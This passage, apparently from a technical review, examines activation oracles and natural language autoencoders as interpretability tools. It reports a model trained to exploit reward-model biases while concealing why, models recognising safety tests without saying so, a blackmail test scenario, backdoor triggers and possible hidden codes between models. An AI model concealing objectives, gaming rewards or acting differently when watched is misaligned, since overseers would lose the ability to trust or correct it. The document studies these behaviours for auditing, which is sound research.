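*Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million such examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target's layers. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The main tests used fine-tuned models that conceal information. In one, Taboo, the target gives hints about a secret word but never says it, and the researcher asks the oracle for the word. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models before fine-tuning, but they matched or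 beat the best earlier method in three of the four main tests.

Nobody can label the true content of an activation, so the training answers come from the text or from the target's instructions. An oracle can therefore learn to reconstruct the text from the activation and answer from the reconstruction. This is called text inversion, and it makes good scores hard to interpret.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* examined the problem in an earlier method that trains a model on the same conversational data. It tested the method on six tasks that required facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 64%, and the same model also averaged 64% when it read the text instead. For Ministral 8B, the averages were 61% with activations and 68% with the text.

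*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* also tested facts that general knowledge couldn't supply, by fine-tuning a target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food. A describing model that had not seen the biographies got every answer wrong. When the describing model was taught the facts and the target was not, it answered correctly in up to 45% of cases, although the target's activations could not have contained the facts. Success on Taboo is compatible with these results, because the secret words are ordinary ones that an oracle has seen in its own training.

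In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found two further problems with oracles they trained for Claude Opus 4.6. First, on a test about the reasons for an answer, simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. The question could be "Why did the assistant answer with this?", for example, or it could ask whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern. Second, the oracles could confidently invent explanations. Asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles learned to answer questions from a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. But however well an oracle is trained, it can still use the question to guess an answer.

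### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't receive a question or learn from labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed it at the AI company Anthropic. It consists of two models that train together:

- The verbaliser takes one activation and writes a description of it, using fewer than 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor takes only the description and returns an activation.

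The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The researchers prompt the verbaliser to write four or five short snippets about a vector. The prompt contains a special token, and they replace its usual embedding with the activation. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its last vector into the reconstruction.

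Let h be the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The fraction of variance explained measures the quality of the reconstruction, as it does for sparse autoencoders.

A description is therefore good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. If the description omits something that shaped the activation, the reconstructor has less information and its error rises.

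Training began with a warm start, because a fresh copy of the target has never received a middle-layer activation as input and produces nonsense when given one. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and listed the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage alone typically brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

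The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. The verbaliser samples several descriptions of each activation and earns higher rewards for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving far from the style of its warm start. The fraction of variance explained grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps and reached 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

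Nothing in the second stage rewards a description for being true, or even readable. Whether it is either has to be tested separately.

### Editing a description to change the output

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and calculated

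Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then added Δ at various strengths to the activation at the line break. Steering succeeded about half the time. At high enough strengths, the rhyme with "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", Δ might promote that word whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that named no number. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation from the system prompt and steered with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering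 with a random vector did. However, the original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Both experiments use the reconstructor to produce a steering vector, so they test only the differences between descriptions. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction is a more demanding test, and it did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. But it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

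### Signs that a model has recognised a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them as tests and behaves differently. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unwritten awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, obtained a description for each token, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. The grading model agreed with two researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

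No one can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers used three manipulations that should make recognition more or less likely.

| Manipulation | Measured awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests compared with ordinary use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a steering vector for "this is a test" | Rose with addition and fell with subtraction on all six tests |
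| Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within noise |

On seven of the ten tests with rates above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives rates of 26% for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

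The first and third manipulations change the text as well as the target's likely awareness of being tested. A verbaliser that detected test-like text from an activation would produce similar results even if the target had not classified the situation as a test. The steering experiment is better evidence that the descriptions depend on the target's state, because the prompts stayed the same. But the steering vector is a direction, so a linear probe might have detected the change too.

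The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, independently for each token, it would wrongly flag 4.9% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure also misses cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them, and even descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the measure between conditions rather than treating it as the probability that a model has recognised a test.

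### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

For a more practical test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in earlier work to have a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and use other tools. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model's odd behaviours exploited the reward-model biases it had learned about.

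Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general text and at the same layer as the NLA. Its features identified individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

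The comparison doesn't isolate how well each method reads an activation. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the invented study, whereas a sparse autoencoder has no such knowledge. When the verbaliser named the study, it might have read this from the activation or recalled it from its own training. Giving the same verbaliser activations from a version of Haiku that wasn't trained on the documents would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers had also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the original rules undervalued it.

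The advantage also depended on the auditor's other tools. An auditor that could search the pretraining documents did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect a known behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found.

### What the method still assumes

NLAs make no explicit assumption that features are directions, but training has to decide what deserves a place in a short description. It does this by squared error, which treats a large part of an activation as more important than a small one. Suppose that an activation stores two unrelated items along perpendicular directions, with the second at a tenth of the first's magnitude:

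h = u + 0.1v,

where u and v each have a variance of 1. The second item contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to a total variance of 1.01. A description that leaves it out completely can still lead to a reconstruction with a fraction of variance explained of

1 − 0.01/1.01 = 0.990.

Later layers might still use the second item, since a weight of 10 is enough to restore its size. At the scores that real NLAs reach, a description could omit much more. An activation could hold one large item and 42 separate items, each with a tenth of its magnitude, and a description of the large one alone would score 1/1.42, or 0.70. The risk of such omissions is greatest for networks that store items by magnitude, as in the onion encoding.

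Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, observed something similar during training on Qwen3-8B. Mossing is also one of the original NLA researchers. Early in training, the descriptions became better at identifying the historical period of a book, or a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Both abilities then declined while reconstruction kept improving. This may be because other details, less useful to an auditor, reduced the squared error more. Comparing models by reconstruction can also mislead. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained a smaller fraction of the variance than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of its descriptions.

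Squared error also ignores an activation's length here, because the researchers scale every activation to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − R‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

As with cosine distance in InversionView, a count stored as an activation's length would therefore go undetected.

A further assumption is that a short text is enough to describe an activation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 500-token text can carry at most about 8,500 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. The layer of 4,096 neurons in the earlier example can carry 65,536 bits. Much of that capacity may be unused or unimportant, but a description has to be selective. Some information may also have no natural expression in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor's hidden trigger, which a model might respond to without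 being able to describe, although mechanistic methods can detect it.

The original NLAs read one layer and one token position at a time. In the audit, an NLA trained just before the middle of the model revealed the idea of reward-model bias, while NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through did not. The online platform Neuronpedia offers NLAs for two open models, each trained at a single layer (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Bazzani and Mossing instead gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers. This helped it find the secret words in six Taboo models, where earlier layers encoded the words more clearly. On most other tests, it did about as well as the standard version or better. However, the reconstructor still had to rebuild only one layer, so training rewarded the use of information from other layers only if it helped rebuild that one.

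NLAs use models that start as copies of the target and so share most of its knowledge. This makes it easier for the verbaliser to learn the target's encodings, but harder to distinguish what an activation contains from what the verbaliser infers. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of an activation's components, whereas a verbaliser can combine several clues into a conclusion that the target never reached. The reconstruction loss only partly prevents this, because a correct inference may help the reconstructor even if the target did not make it.

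### False statements, private codes and copied text

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text, a problem known as confabulation. For example, the description for a text about historical records from Korea's Joseon dynasty referred to a source that the text did not mention. Such errors tend to be related to the text's subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur in descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for repeated themes and checking important findings with other methods.

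The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one. Deleting a false statement related to the subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. The wrong king's name may help the reconstructor by pointing it towards Korean history, even though it misleads a human reader. Reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence about individual statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that the fraction of variance explained compares vectors rather than claims.

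Denamganaï (2026) tested this with a released NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The test used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then selected the description whose activation was closest to the real one. It selected the correct description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a copy of the correct description with one statement altered, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", it selected the correct one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so 60.2% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

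This small test covers one NLA and assumes the verbaliser's original description is true. If an original statement was already false, there was no reason for it to beat the altered one. The altered versions also changed only 2–4% of the words, so we would expect similar reconstructions. Still, the experiment shows that a description can identify the right activation almost perfectly without being reliable in its details.

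Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false statements by adding a reward from a language model that checked descriptions against the text. The reward made descriptions vaguer and more hedged when they applied it throughout training. Applying it for only the last 50 steps substantially improved accuracy with little loss on other tests, except for lower sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected by steering.

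The two models might also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a reader can't see. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained rose. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. These changes reduced the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to a short paragraph reduced it more, but those edits also removed information. Denamganaï found that paraphrasing a description moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of another conversation did. These checks are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but a code that depended on which topics a description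 mentions would survive paraphrasing or translation.

The verbaliser could also copy the input, since a reconstructor that receives the text can largely recompute the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation, but they argue that complete copying is impossible because the contexts are longer than the descriptions. Partial copying can still score well, however, so a high score doesn't show that a description goes beyond the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It reached a fraction of variance explained of 0.64, within the original NLAs' range of 0.6–0.8, although the models and layers differ. One of their own variants, which read 12 neighbouring activations, scored about 0.8 and shared 11.2 consecutive tokens with the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

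### Whether descriptions reveal more than the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to evaluate the descriptions. To show that an NLA adds information, researchers need a case where the answer can't be worked out from the input text alone.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same prompt to three taboo models, which are versions of one model fine-tuned to hide different words, and applied a verbaliser trained on the original model. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each model. Text inversion can't explain this, because the text was identical. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's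 and had a verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models left out of that training.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but doesn't report when asked. They used blog posts, old books and essays by people with different native languages, and removed documents that gave away the answer. They asked Qwen3-8B for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document.

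This suggests that Qwen3-8B's activations contained clues that it didn't use when answering directly. But the verbaliser is a trained language model, and its warm start taught it to write down text features that Claude had identified, so some of the improvement could come from inferences that the verbaliser learned to make. A stronger model could also get the information from the document without the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate with the document alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions.

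*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of whether interpretability tools help predict the effect of changing a prompt, and the result was negative. Two of the researchers had also led the work on NLAs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

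They built a set of true and false claims from many such experiments, each claim being that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. An AI agent read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

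Agents given any of the three tools did no better than agents given only the transcript, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result held for agents based on models from three companies, and after an automated search for better prompts and settings. The tools' outputs changed the agents' answers, but the helpful and misleading cases cancelled out. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had an NLA description that explicitly stated the cause.

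Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools had done better on models like those in Taboo because fine-tuning implants something that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an unexpected word in a description stands out. The cause of an ordinary behaviour, in their view, is usually already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part matters.

One defence of NLAs is that their main use is to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led researchers to a fault in the training data: some prompts had been translated into English, but their answers were still in the original languages. But Karvonen and colleagues found that, in this and three other published cases, Opus could guess the cause from a description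 of the behaviour alone. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote those descriptions of behaviour, which may have made guessing easier.

The negative result doesn't show that activations lack the missing information. Current tools may fail to extract it, or finding a cause may require the model's weights as well as its activations. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method improved the results. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.
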